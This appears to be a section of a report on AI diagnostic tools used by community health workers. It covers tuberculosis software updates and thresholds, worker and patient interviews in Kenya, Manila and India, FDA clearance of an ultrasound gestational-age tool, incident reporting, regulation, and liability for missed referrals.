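The two products' scores changed in opposite directions. The newer Lunit version gave higher scores, so a programme that kept its old threshold would have done 36% more sputum tests and found 7% more cases. Its laboratory would have noticed the extra tests within days. After the researchers reset the threshold, the new version found the same number of cases as the old one, with slightly more tests. It distinguished sick from healthy people a little better overall, mainly among older men with a history of tuberculosis, but the gain was at thresholds too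 strict for most screening programmes.

The newer CAD4TB version gave lower scores, so keeping the threshold at 40 would have reduced sensitivity from 89% to 67%, and this drop would have been much harder to notice. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis. Version 6 would refer about 670 people and find nine cases, while version 7 would refer about 160 and find seven. The share of positive sputum tests would rise from 1.3% to 4.2%, so a supervisor who watched only that figure would think the update had improved the programme.

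The three versions of CAD4TB in that study separated sick from healthy people about equally well. Almost all the danger came from keeping an old threshold after an update. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating new versions "as if they were new products altogether". That is sensible for WHO and national authorities, but a district programme can run a smaller check by storing several hundred X-rays from people with known sputum results, running every new version on them, and resetting the threshold before the update reaches the field. The set should include X-rays from people with low scores, which means testing some people whom the software cleared. Codlin and colleagues note that their own collection has too few normal X-rays to choose a threshold for routine use, because radiologists had decided who got a sputum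 test.

The programme also has to know that an update is coming. According to Codlin and colleagues, users rather than manufacturers have so far discovered that a new algorithm had changed the scores. A contract could require notice and give the programme the right to refuse an update it has not yet tested. The same applies to gestational age and cough apps, whose users may never see a score and so would be even less likely to notice a change.

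### Comparison groups and cleared patients

Records from before and after a change are a poor substitute for a comparison group, because the change may not explain all of the difference between them. In Tondo, 4.9% of people screened had confirmed tuberculosis while the threshold was 28, and 4.2% did after it rose to 32. Raising the threshold should have missed only about one case in 50, which would lower the figure from 4.9% to 4.8%. The rest of the fall may be due to chance or to the neighbourhoods the truck visited in those months.

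Programmes can often get a fair comparison cheaply, because they rarely start everywhere at once. If 20 villages are to receive an app over a year, the district can draw lots for the order and compare the villages that have it with those still waiting. The district would need to count cases from all sources, including people who went to a clinic on their own initiative. Otherwise, an app that found the same patients two weeks earlier would appear to have found extra ones.

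The disease register is often the cheapest source of information about patients whom the software cleared. A tuberculosis programme can search it for people cleared in the previous six months. The count is only a rough guide to missed cases, because some of these people will have caught the disease after screening, and some whom the software missed will have moved away or died without a diagnosis. The search still identifies X-rays for an expert to re-read. This check would take much longer for cervical screening, because precancer usually takes years to become cancer. A sample of women with green lights would therefore need a specialist examination soon after screening.

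Testing a sample of people who score below the threshold gives a better estimate of how many cases it misses. In the last phase at Tondo, about 4,260 people scored below 32. Those with symptoms gave sputum anyway, but the others did not. If 0.5% of the 4,260 had tuberculosis, that would be 21 people, compared with the 239 the programme found. The higher threshold saved 402 tests. If the programme had used them on a random sample of the 4,260, it would have had an 87% chance of finding at least one case at that rate. If all 402 people had tested negative, it could have been fairly confident that it had missed no more than about 32 cases.

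## What health workers and patients report in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can explain odd records. In the screening programme in Tondo, researchers learned by asking that a radiologist sometimes ticked a finding on the report form without believing it was there. The programme's records show a supervisor how many X-rays the software flagged, but not this kind of detail. Interviews and surveys are also almost the only way to find out how a device affects a worker's day or her standing with patients. They are poor evidence, though, of a device's accuracy or its users' skill.

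### A survey in 12 countries

The Community Health Impact Coalition, which campaigns for community health workers to be paid, surveyed more than 200 of them in 12 countries. Last Mile Health, which runs community health programmes with African governments, reports that 80% of respondents already use AI tools in their daily work, 50% have had no training or only very brief training, and one in six don't feel confident about when to question or override an AI recommendation.

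Last Mile Health does not explain how the Coalition recruited these workers, and no fuller report of the survey appears to be public. This matters because if the Coalition sent a link by phone to workers it already knew, it would have reached people who use their phones more than most. Blondino, Knoepflmacher and colleagues surveyed 1,141 community health workers in 28 countries about digital tools in general, so a larger survey is feasible. But to estimate how many workers use AI, drawing names at random from a health ministry's register would help more than surveying more people.

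Last Mile Health doesn't define "AI tools" either. The tools may mostly be chatbots, since more than half of the programmes in Miller's mapping use language models or other generative AI. In a separate Coalition survey that Miller describes, 61% of 28 organisations running community health worker programmes were piloting AI tools, but only one reported meaningful integration with a national health system. Since so few programmes have got beyond a pilot, many of the 80% presumably use a general chatbot on their own phones. The figure is therefore not evidence that four in five community health workers use a diagnostic device.

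If the same people answered the questions about training and confidence, at least 33% of all respondents had little or no training but did not report a lack of confidence (50% minus 17%). Some of them may judge a chatbot's advice well, because they can compare it with what they know. But their confidence doesn't show that they would catch errors, and nurses in the earlier experiment accepted half of the wrong recommendations. According to Miller, 57% of the organisations rated their own AI capacity as solid, while nearly two-thirds thought that the health systems around them were not ready or only minimally ready.

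### A skin app in Kenya

In *Frontline Health Workers’ Perspectives*, Quilter, Nyangacha and colleagues (2026) report what 36 health workers in Kenya thought of a WHO app for skin diseases after using it for several months in 2024. The worker photographs the patient's skin and uploads the picture to two models, one for 12 neglected tropical diseases, such as leprosy, and one for 24 common conditions. Each model returns a few possible diagnoses with low, medium or high confidence.

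None of the 36 was a community health worker. Twenty-six were doctors, clinical officers or other clinicians, seven were nurses, two were public health officers and one was a pharmacy technician. Most could therefore examine and diagnose patients themselves, and most described comparing their diagnosis with the app's. One clinical officer became suspicious when the app suggested yaws, which is uncommon in the region, and asked the patient more questions. Others looked up conditions they hadn't heard of. The app takes its content from a WHO training manual that only one of the 36 had known about, so it taught people things they hadn't learned from the manual.

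When workers disagreed with the app, they usually consulted a colleague or referred the patient to a dermatologist. A minority treated the app's answer as final, including a public health officer who took it as "100% this is the skin condition". When the app agreed with workers, they felt more comfortable going ahead with treatment. Agreement is more reassuring if the worker and the app make independent errors, but both rely heavily on what the skin looks like, so a patch of leprosy that resembles a fungal infection could mislead both.

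The biggest change workers reported was in referral. Before they had the app, they sent most skin patients to dermatology clinics, some of which opened only once a week or once a month, and many patients dropped out along the way. With the app, they treated more patients themselves, which saved those patients time and fares. But fewer patients now see a dermatologist who could correct a wrong diagnosis, and the interviews can't show whether the patients who weren't referred received the right treatment. Quilter and colleagues suggest that the algorithm should favour sensitivity, because fewer of the cases it misses now reach a dermatologist.

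With the app, workers less often used another informal check, which was to call two or three colleagues into the room to look at a puzzling lesion. Patients had felt ashamed when this happened or concluded that the clinician didn't know what to do. The app gave them more privacy, but workers got fewer second opinions. A clinic could protect privacy and still get second opinions by having colleagues discuss the case outside the consulting room.

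Workers also reported that the app's image check sometimes rejected photographs of patients with the message "not human skin". One clinician tried several times with more light and different postures, but still failed. This happened in front of the patient, who might feel stigmatised or think the worker was incompetent. Some workers thought the app failed to recognise dark skin, but about 70% of its training images showed dark skin, so that may not be the reason. Only a test on photographs of patients with different skin tones could settle the question. An accuracy study that left out rejected photographs would not have revealed the problem.

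The app kept its treatment advice in a separate section, and several workers complained that it gave none. One searched Google for it. Accuracy figures would not have revealed this problem, which the developers could fix by linking each diagnosis to its treatment page.

These accounts are probably somewhat too favourable. The project had trained the workers and paid for their mobile data, and some of the researchers had helped develop the app. The researchers used independent facilitators to reduce the pressure to be polite, but this can't remove it entirely. Of the 47 people who started using the app, 11 missed the second workshop, where the interviews took place, and Quilter and colleagues note that those people may have used the app less.

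### Patients and radiologists in Manila

In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Phillips, Galvan and colleagues (2026) studied the tuberculosis programme whose thresholds appeared in the previous section. They interviewed 16 people who had just been screened, eight members of the charity's staff and seven local doctors and officials, and held group discussions with 19 community leaders. The software had been in use for about three months.

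Many patients liked the software, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in the lungs. They got a result quickly, without a long queue or a second visit, and most thought the technology made the result more accurate. One man said that people blink, but a computer "doesn't make mistakes". Another believed that it could "detect all your diseases". Because the software checks only for tuberculosis, a patient who believes this and gets a low score might stop looking for the cause of his cough. Other patients came because they needed a certificate for work, which gave them a practical reason to treat a low score as proof of health.

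Conflicting results confused people. "The X-ray was negative, the sputum was positive," one woman said. Such a result meant the programme had worked, because it tested sputum from anyone with symptoms, whatever their X-ray score, to find cases the X-ray can miss. Before the scan, staff could briefly explain that it checks only for tuberculosis, that it can miss the disease, and that a positive sputum test counts even if the X-ray looked clear. Some patients and community leaders were already wary of the unfamiliar technology, and one man said he would rather see a doctor who could find out what was wrong with him.

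Staff reported that the software saved them a lot of manual data entry and let the radiologists concentrate on X-rays that scored above the threshold. They also valued it as a second opinion, because they looked again when they disagreed with it. With experience, they noticed patterns in its mistakes, such as scores that were too high in older people with previous lung disease and false alarms when a patient hadn't breathed in fully. A new programme could check such observations against sputum results and then turn them into training cases.

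The radiologists could no longer decide who gave sputum, but they still felt responsible for the outcome. One wanted to be able to order a test for people below the threshold, but admitted this would use up resources. When the software flagged an X-ray that looked normal to a radiologist, the radiologist still had to write a report describing the findings. One admitted to ticking the lesion that the software suggested "even though I don't agree".

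An auditor who compared those reports with the software's results would count false agreement as real. The programme could prevent this by adding a box for "looks normal to me". It could also give the radiologists a few discretionary tests a week for low-scoring patients. Like any targeted audit, these tests would not measure the overall miss rate, but they would show whether the radiologists' doubts were usually justified.

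Staff also had trouble with the heat maps. Two X-rays that scored 94 and 95 had very different colour patterns, and staff had to learn to base referral decisions on the score. They described these mainly as problems of the first weeks, so interviews a year later might have been more positive, or might have shown that staff had stopped noticing disagreements.

### Scanning until the answer changes

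*It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports on telephone interviews with 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. None had used a diagnostic device, so they first watched a short film in which a worker scans a sick baby with a phone app and diagnoses pneumonia. The researchers worried that participants would praise the app out of politeness, so they made two versions of the film, one in which the baby's mother welcomes the app and one in which she distrusts it.

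Although the film mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, the workers generally trusted it and often assumed that it knew more than they did. They weren't very worried about losing their jobs, and they hoped to learn from the app and expected it to earn them more respect in the village. They also thought they would recognise a wrong diagnosis, and most often proposed to correct it by running the app again until it gave the answer they expected. *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (Vota, 2026) reports that 12 workers proposed this.

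Repeating a scan is sensible after a poor picture, but repeating it to settle a disagreement lets the worker choose the result. Suppose each scan of a healthy child has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. A worker who is sure that the child has pneumonia, and scans up to five times, will get the alarm she expects 41% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because the same model tends to give the same result for the same child. If the phone stored only the final result, the register would again show perfect agreement between worker and device. Saving every attempt would let a supervisor see the repeated scans.

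Having the app explain itself may not fully solve this, because health workers can misread the explanations. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, let community health workers in rural India try a mock tool that predicted jaundice in newborns and explained its predictions. The reported benefits included learning new skills and greater trust from patients. However, *We Are Tired of Explaining* summarises research in which ASHAs widely misinterpreted even simple visual explanations of a diagnosis. A worker can sincerely report that an explanation helped her even if she misread it, so researchers should also ask her what it meant.

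### Workload, phones and reputation

Vota argues that community health workers' distrust of AI is reasonable because most are volunteers or receive stipends that don't cover their costs, and AI tools give them more data to enter and faulty apps to deal with, often so that a government can monitor them. His point about unpaid work is important, but his evidence of distrust is weaker than his title implies, since the Uttar Pradesh interviews he cites found almost unconditional trust. He also writes that nobody claims these tools reduce the workload, but the Manila staff did. They worked for a well-funded charity and could call on technicians, so their experience may not apply to a volunteer looking after 1,000 villagers.

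These tools can also shift work to supervisors. In the *ASHABot* study, health workers in India treated the chatbot's answers as authoritative. Supervisors supplied the answers it lacked, and worried about the extra work and being held accountable. A programme that sends doubtful scans to a supervisor should expect the same concerns, and should decide in advance who is responsible if the supervisor misreads one.

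Many of the problems come from using workers' own phones. The Kenyan project gave each participant 5,000 shillings (nearly $40) for mobile data, because the skin app's AI works only online. A nurse at a small facility found one spot where pictures uploaded faster, while others couldn't use the app at all when the network was down. In Devex's *Can AI help lighten the load for community health workers?*, Saida Shisia Odour, who supervises community health workers in Kakamega County, Kenya, says that remote areas have no power. The workers in Andhra Pradesh who disliked having villagers cough near their phones were worried about infection.

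A device can raise or lower a worker's standing. Colleagues of one Kenyan clinician phoned for help with skin patients even on the clinician's days off, and patients recommended the clinic to their neighbours. Some workers let patients watch the diagnosis appear on the phone, which led to longer conversations. Other patients refused to be photographed after years of failed treatment. Being known as the person with the app is rewarding for workers who get few other rewards, but it may also make them reluctant to tell a patient or a researcher that the app was wrong.

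### Advice for developers and governments

Hodges, Crissman and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers*, examined how programmes in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria had developed and used AI on phones. This preprint from Duke University is presumably better evidence about how the programmes ran than about workers' private experience, because the university's review board decided that it was not research with human subjects. Hodges and colleagues see opportunities to replace slow paper records, improve diagnosis and fill gaps in supervision, and they make four recommendations to developers, the organisations that run programmes, and governments.

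1. *Support the workers.* Treat community health work as a profession, pay for it and train people properly. If a device adds 20 minutes to each home visit, somebody has to pay for those minutes or remove another task.
2. *Fit the existing digital systems.* The Kenyan workers wanted the skin app to connect to the national electronic records, partly so that a referral would reach the next facility before the patient did.
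3. *Design and train the software for local conditions.* The "not human skin" message is the kind of failure that a few weeks of testing in Kenyan clinics could have uncovered before the app's release.
4. *Manage data responsibly and follow privacy law.* This has to include what workers do outside the app. Before the skin app arrived, many in Kenya were already sending photographs of patients to dermatologists on WhatsApp.

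In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry run a call centre where clinical supervisors use an AI tool to advise community health workers on difficult cases. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used it, in over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports that 90% were resolved, meaning that the worker got the guidance she asked for. That helps a worker who is alone with a sick child, but it doesn't establish that the guidance was right. The partners now plan to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers, without a supervisor on the line to question its answers. Before they do, they could have clinicians review a random sample of the calls and count how often the supervisor corrected the tool.

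## Approvals, incident reports and legal responsibility

Health workers who can't check a device's results depend on a regulator to have examined the device before they receive it. Butterfly Network's gestational-age tool, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale on 27 March 2026, is a good test case for how much that examination covers. The two documents the FDA (2026) published are its letter to Butterfly and a summary of the evidence, which Butterfly wrote.

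### What the FDA cleared

The tool may estimate the age of a single pregnancy in the womb that is "presumed to be" between 16 and 37 weeks. Only "qualified and trained healthcare professionals in environments where healthcare is provided" may use it. The estimate is extra information and is "not intended to be used for prenatal management and/or delivery planning".

These limits assume that somebody already knows roughly how old the pregnancy is and has confirmed a single fetus in the womb, which usually takes a scan.

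To test the finished product, Butterfly recruited 111 pregnant women in the United States. Ninety-four had their scans at the company's offices in Massachusetts and New York. Seven physicians and six sonographers operated the tool, and no nurse, midwife or community health worker took part. Of the 111 women, 104 had no listed medical condition and one had diabetes.

Each woman had scans with two Butterfly probes, the iQ+ and the newer iQ3, and a sonographer also measured the fetus. The table shows how far each estimate differed from the gestational age calculated from the woman's last period. About 95% of differences should lie within each range, and a negative number means the estimate was lower.

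| Weeks of pregnancy | Women | Tool with iQ+ (days) | Tool with iQ3 (days) | Sonographer (days) | Error Butterfly defined as acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 21 | 28 | −7 to 12 | −11 to 10 | −7 to 11 | 10 days |
| 22 to 27 | 37 or 38 | −8 to 13 | −9 to 10 | −7 to 13 | 14 days |
| 28 to 37 | 45 | −18 to 19 | −20 to 14 | −17 to 20 | 30 days |

The date of the last menstrual period is a poor reference standard for gestational age. In the accuracy study by Stringer and colleagues, it was wrong by about a week on average, so much of the spread in the table may come from the reference and not the tool. The test shows that the tool and a sonographer give broadly similar estimates, but not how accurate either is. The limit for late pregnancy is also very loose, since an estimate of 32 weeks would pass for a woman who was 36 weeks pregnant.

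The tool's estimates varied with the probe. With the iQ3, they were 2.5 days lower than sonographers' measurements of the same women before 28 weeks and 4.9 days lower after that. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. With the iQ+, there was no clear difference. According to the summary, subgroup analyses showed no appreciable difference from sonographers, which is fair by the 30-day standard. But a programme that replaced its older iQ+ probes with iQ3s could see its estimates shift by several days with no change in the software.

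The summary also cites the university study behind the model, in which the model's average error was 3.9 days, compared with 4.7 for sonographers. In Zambia, the model's average error was a full day smaller than the sonographers'. The Zambian result is relevant African evidence, but the study tested the model during development, not the product that Butterfly sells.

### What comparison with an older device establishes

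Butterfly used the 510(k) route, in which the FDA decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Butterfly mainly compared the new tool with its own iQ3 system, which has an identical probe. It argued that the tool raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness because the existing app already calculates gestational age when a user measures the fetus by hand. It also compared the tool with a GE Healthcare machine that measures the fetus automatically.

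To get FDA clearance, Butterfly had to test the software, the electrical safety and how easily people could use the tool. It must now control design changes and report serious incidents. But the clearance doesn't establish that the tool improves women's care, or that a user with a day's training would do as well as a sonographer.

The comparison also leaves out one reason the older method is safe. A person who measures a fetus by hand has to look at it and would probably notice a second head or a missing heartbeat.

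Butterfly did more than many manufacturers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 218 had no clinical performance study, and the public documents didn't make clear whether another 180 had one.

### The launch in Malawi and Uganda

Butterfly Network announced the tool's launch in Malawi and Uganda in October 2025, while the FDA was still reviewing it, so the FDA's later clearance can't have been the basis for the launch. The announcement doesn't name the national approvals under which the company launched the tool.

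The announcement also describes a different product from the one the FDA later cleared. The announced tool was for "lower skilled healthcare workers" and required no training, while the FDA permits use by qualified, trained users. The announcement promised that clinicians could use the result to time life-saving medicines and procedures, which is hard to distinguish from the prenatal management excluded by the US clearance. The FDA's limits apply to sales in the United States, and Malawi and Uganda can set their own. Still, a district health officer who has heard only that the tool is "FDA-cleared" would misunderstand what the FDA accepted.

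Butterfly Network (2026) stated that the clearance "enables expedited pathways" to other parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Many regulators with few staff rely on another country's review instead of repeating it. This is sensible for electrical safety, which doesn't depend on who uses the device, but less so for accuracy, because the users and patients in the US test were so different from local ones. A regulator could accept the FDA's work on the hardware and ask for a local accuracy test with the workers who will use the tool.

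That regulator would also have to decide whether to keep the ban on prenatal management. If it keeps the ban, a clinic has little reason to buy the tool, since clinics date pregnancies in order to make decisions about them. If it drops the ban, it needs evidence beyond the FDA's file. The study in Lusaka and Chapel Hill provides some of that evidence for newly trained clinicians. However, UNC (2026) lists Stringer and Pokaprakarn, who led that study, among the tool's inventors, and the university has licensed the technology to Butterfly. A test by people with no connection to the university or Butterfly would be more convincing.

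### When a less trained worker holds the probe

The clearance doesn't physically prevent a community health worker from using the tool. In the United States, the FDA regulates what manufacturers sell and claim, and mostly lets states and employers decide who may do which medical task. Elsewhere, the health ministry usually decides what a community health worker may do. A worker outside the group named in the clearance may therefore be acting lawfully even though the device's approval doesn't cover her.

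A ministry could argue from this wording that a certified community health worker is a "trained healthcare professional" and that a village home is an environment where healthcare is provided. Butterfly did test the equipment against a technical standard for home healthcare, but the standard covers matters such as electric shock, and a probe that meets it can still give a wrong result.

A manufacturer that limits who may use its tool moves risk to the programme, because if a volunteer's scan goes wrong, the manufacturer can reply that it never offered the tool for volunteers. Before starting, a programme should ask the manufacturer to confirm in writing that the programme's workers are permitted users. If the manufacturer refuses, the programme needs its own accuracy test and the ministry's permission, and should expect to bear most of the responsibility.

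Some projects avoid having to register a device by calling the work research. Koot and colleagues had permission from national and local health authorities to study their unregistered cervix camera, and they did not use its results to decide anyone's care. A programme that did use the results this way could not reasonably rely on the same permission.

### Changing the software after approval

An approval applies to the version the regulator examined. The FDA's letter refers Butterfly to guidance on which software changes require a new application. Even when a change doesn't need a new application, the company must review it, approve it and keep a record.

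Since 2022, US law has offered another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes it covers without applying again. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a model that estimates gestational age every year on scans from more women, and promise to release only versions that do at least as well on a fixed set of test scans. That plan wouldn't cover adding a breech detector. Butterfly's summary doesn't mention a predetermined change control plan.

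The update to the tuberculosis software CAD4TB would have passed a test of how well it separated sick from healthy people, even though it missed far more cases at the old threshold. A plan should therefore also require a test at the thresholds that programmes use.

Outside the United States, such a plan doesn't oblige anyone to tell a clinic or its national regulator about an update. The Indian team behind the cervix camera updated phones in Bangladesh and Uganda remotely whenever staff connected the phones to a computer. These updates improved the exchange of data with medical records, but the same connection could have delivered a new AI model. A national regulator could require the manufacturer, as a condition of approval, to report each version's number and release date.

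### Incident reports and recalls

The FDA publishes incident reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023 that they could link to 823 AI devices. Most concerned just two products: a laboratory machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood-sugar monitor.

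The reports were often too incomplete to be useful. None gave the location of the event, 73% didn't show whether a health professional had made the report, and 32% had no date. Only two reports recorded a death, and the information in both suggested that the device wasn't the cause.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* quotes a report to the FDA alleging that Sonio Detect, software that helps analyse fetal images, "wrongly labels fetal structures". The article dates the report to June 2025 in one place and June 2022 in another. The report doesn't mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, told Reuters that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action, but nobody has publicly established who is right.

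Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. None of the cases that Reuters or Babic and colleagues describe involves an automated malaria microscope or tuberculosis screening software. This is only weak evidence that those products are safe, because health programmes use many of them in countries whose incidents may never be reported to the FDA.

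Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem than incident reports, because someone has decided to act. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference became much less certain once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices, so it doesn't prove that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

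Problems with how people used a device were more strongly linked to recalls. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). This matters for users with little training, especially because companies sometimes blame users for incidents. Medtronic, for example, told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents with its heart monitors. If many users make the same mistake after the recommended training, the manufacturer should change the device or the training rather than treat each case as one person's failure.

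### Why few reports do not show few errors

For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching incident report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. They matched records by name and may have missed some. Even so, finding no report or notice for a device didn't mean it had no serious fault.

A missed case becomes a report only if several people act. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis was negative but who later had severe chest pain. A hospital scan showed that the earlier result was wrong, and the company investigated and blamed an analyst's mistake. The error was discovered because the patient returned to a hospital that had both a scanner and the earlier result. A woman whom a device wrongly clears in a village may have access to neither, for the same reasons that missed cases don't show up in referral records.

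Suppose a device wrongly clears 100 women in a year, and half of them reach a hospital with complications. If staff link one in ten of those 50 cases to the earlier scan, and one in ten of the linked cases leads to a report, the expected number of reports for the year is 0.5 and the most likely number is zero.

Many errors don't count as incidents. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease in someone who turns out to be healthy. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five people with that result should be healthy. If the device reports 80% for 100 people and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong, but no one could tell from a single patient's report. If a pregnancy-dating tool underestimated gestational age by five days on a new probe, the error would be just as hard to detect from individual cases.

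A large number of reports can also mislead. According to Reuters, a navigation system for sinus surgery drew eight reports of malfunction or injury in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Without the number of operations in each period, nobody can tell whether the risk rose. The system's owner says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

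Community health workers often have nobody to tell when something goes wrong with a device. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators. India collects incident reports through its Materiovigilance Programme but doesn't publish them, and South Africa has no public database of incidents. Most databases also don't identify which devices use AI. A programme can set up its own reporting system by putting a telephone number on the back of every device. Workers should be able to report that a result seemed wrong without having to prove that it was, and someone should tell them what happened next.

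### Rules in the countries that use the devices

Koot and colleagues found no government policy on AI in cervical screening in Bangladesh or Uganda, although in both countries a government agency has to permit the use of a medical device. The gap is in rules for using a device once it is permitted. The researchers want governments to decide when software may make the first assessment and what a worker should do when she disagrees with it.

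South Africa licenses the companies that make, import or distribute medical devices. According to Ong and colleagues, the public can look up these companies but not the individual devices. A clinic manager who wants to know whether a particular ultrasound app is approved must ask the supplier or the regulator.

India treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device. Its Medical Devices Rules of 2017 sort products into four classes by risk, and manufacturers and importers need a licence for all but the lowest-risk ones. The health authorities that run the programme decide separately whether an ASHA may use the product.

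The World Health Organization (WHO) published its most direct guidance for regulators on AI in health in 2023. It advises them to require a clear statement of intended use, tests on data from outside the training set, and monitoring throughout a product's life. These are good things for a ministry to ask of a manufacturer. But the guidance isn't binding, and a country with two device reviewers can't follow all of it.

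European rules matter because African and Asian programmes also buy devices made for the European market, which need a CE mark. Most AI medical devices will have to meet the European Union's AI Act as well as its device rules. The original deadline was August 2027 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*). An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) moved the deadline for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The political deal in May exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but gave medical devices only a limited mechanism for removing duplicate requirements (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus*, 2026).

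A separate proposal from December 2025 would loosen the device rules. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the proposal would put some software in a lower risk class and extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 days to 30. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) adds that the proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. If the proposal becomes law, a CE mark on a pocket device could mean less outside scrutiny than it does now.

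### India's ultrasound law

Indian ASHAs use phone apps to assess coughs and newborns, but a programme couldn't simply give them ultrasound probes. The Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act of 1994 bans tests to determine the sex of a fetus, because some families use them to abort girls. To enforce the ban, the Act requires anyone who offers pregnancy scans to register the premises, and it allows sellers to supply machines only to registered buyers. The operator must be a doctor with specified qualifications or training. Rules added in 2012 restrict portable machines to registered premises and certain mobile clinics.

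ASHAs, nurses and midwives can't meet these conditions. The Act also requires a detailed record of every scan of a pregnant woman. An incomplete record counts as a breach unless the person who did the scan can prove otherwise, and a first offence can bring up to three years in prison. These risks are severe for a worker who depends on others for her forms, training and phone.

The law probably covers Butterfly's blind-sweep tool, even though its user sees no picture and the software doesn't report the baby's sex. The law applies to equipment that is *capable* of revealing the sex, and the tool is part of an app that also shows live images from the same probe. The user can also upload the results to Butterfly's cloud for medical staff to see.

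The argument would be stronger for a sealed device that never displayed an image, encrypted its recordings and worked only with approved software. Even then, the recordings might show the baby's sex to anyone who got past the encryption, and a developer could train software to recognise it. The government could exempt such devices, perhaps starting with a supervised trial in a few districts. Until it does, or a court rules on the point, a programme should assume that the Act applies in full. ASHAs can still register pregnancies and bring women to a registered clinic, much as the volunteers in Kilifi did.

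### Who could be responsible for a missed referral

Suppose a community health worker scans a woman who is 37 weeks pregnant with a breech baby. The device shows a green light, so the woman goes home, and the baby dies during a home birth. Liability law differs between countries, but a court would usually ask who had a duty to the woman, who failed to meet it, and whether a referral would have prevented the death.

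*The worker* is the easiest person to blame because she is the one the family met. Women may already see the decision as hers. In the survey by Koot and colleagues, only 127 of 259 women in Uganda trusted an assessment by the device, and the women relied more on the health worker's opinion. She deserves blame if she skipped half the sweeps, or ignored heavy bleeding despite being trained to refer it whatever the light showed. If she followed her training, she could not have known the light was wrong. Punishing her in that case would leave the model uncorrected and teach her colleagues to hide mistakes.

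*The supervisor* could have noticed that the worker's sweeps were poor or that she flagged far fewer women than her colleagues. This criticism is fair if the supervisor had the recordings and time to review them, but not if the supervisor was a nurse who oversaw 40 workers, received no recordings and had no training in ultrasound.

*The programme* chose the device, the users, the length of the training and the referral rule. It is the only party that can compare results across all of its workers and arrange an audit. In its defence, it may have relied on an official approval and the manufacturer's accuracy figures, and a small charity can't retest every product it buys. That defence is much weaker if the programme gave the device to people outside the approved group or never re-read any of the scans the device had cleared.

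*The manufacturer* controls the model and the quality check, often sets the threshold, and may know of similar errors elsewhere. In its defence, no test finds every case, so one missed breech baby doesn't prove that the device was defective. The manufacturer can also point to the device's stated limits. Butterfly doesn't claim that its tool detects breech babies, and even the tool's estimate of gestational age is not for planning a delivery. Where several companies are involved, each may blame another. In the lawsuits over the sinus system that Reuters describes, Acclarent denies the allegations and argues that it only distributed the product. With Butterfly's tool, the university invented the model, but Butterfly applied for the clearance and so is responsible to the FDA. Their licence agreement may determine who pays if the training data caused an error.

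*The ministry* may have authorised the task without setting up a reporting route, paying for supervision or providing transport. But it can't oversee every home visit, and without the device the woman might have had no scan at all. Some countries also limit lawsuits against the state.

Whoever had control over an error should be responsible for it. The manufacturer and the programme should therefore answer for most mistakes the worker cannot see, and the worker only for departing from her training. WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI in health discusses both holding everyone who developed and deployed a system jointly responsible and setting up funds that compensate patients without proof of fault. Such a fund would suit families who could never afford to sue a foreign company. It would also have to investigate each case, or the same error could continue elsewhere.

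### The records needed to decide

| Question about the missed referral | Record that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the worker make the sweeps properly? | Original video, including rejected attempts |
| What did the device report, and on what basis? | Result, score, threshold, probe and software version |
| Did the worker disagree? | Her own judgement, with the time she entered it |
| Was there another reason to refer? | Danger signs, last period and height of the womb |
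| What were her instructions? | Her training record and the referral rule in force that day |
| Did the referral fail after she made it? | Times of referral and arrival, and the hospital's response |
| Did anyone know of the problem already? | Earlier complaints, audit results and update notices |

The cervix camera produced several of these records automatically. It stored the pictures under a code that users couldn't remove, along with the date, the device, the health worker's assessment and the software's result. A similar file for a blind sweep would show whether the worker had followed the device or overruled it. If the file also included the software version and threshold, reviewers could check whether the same recording would get a different result today.

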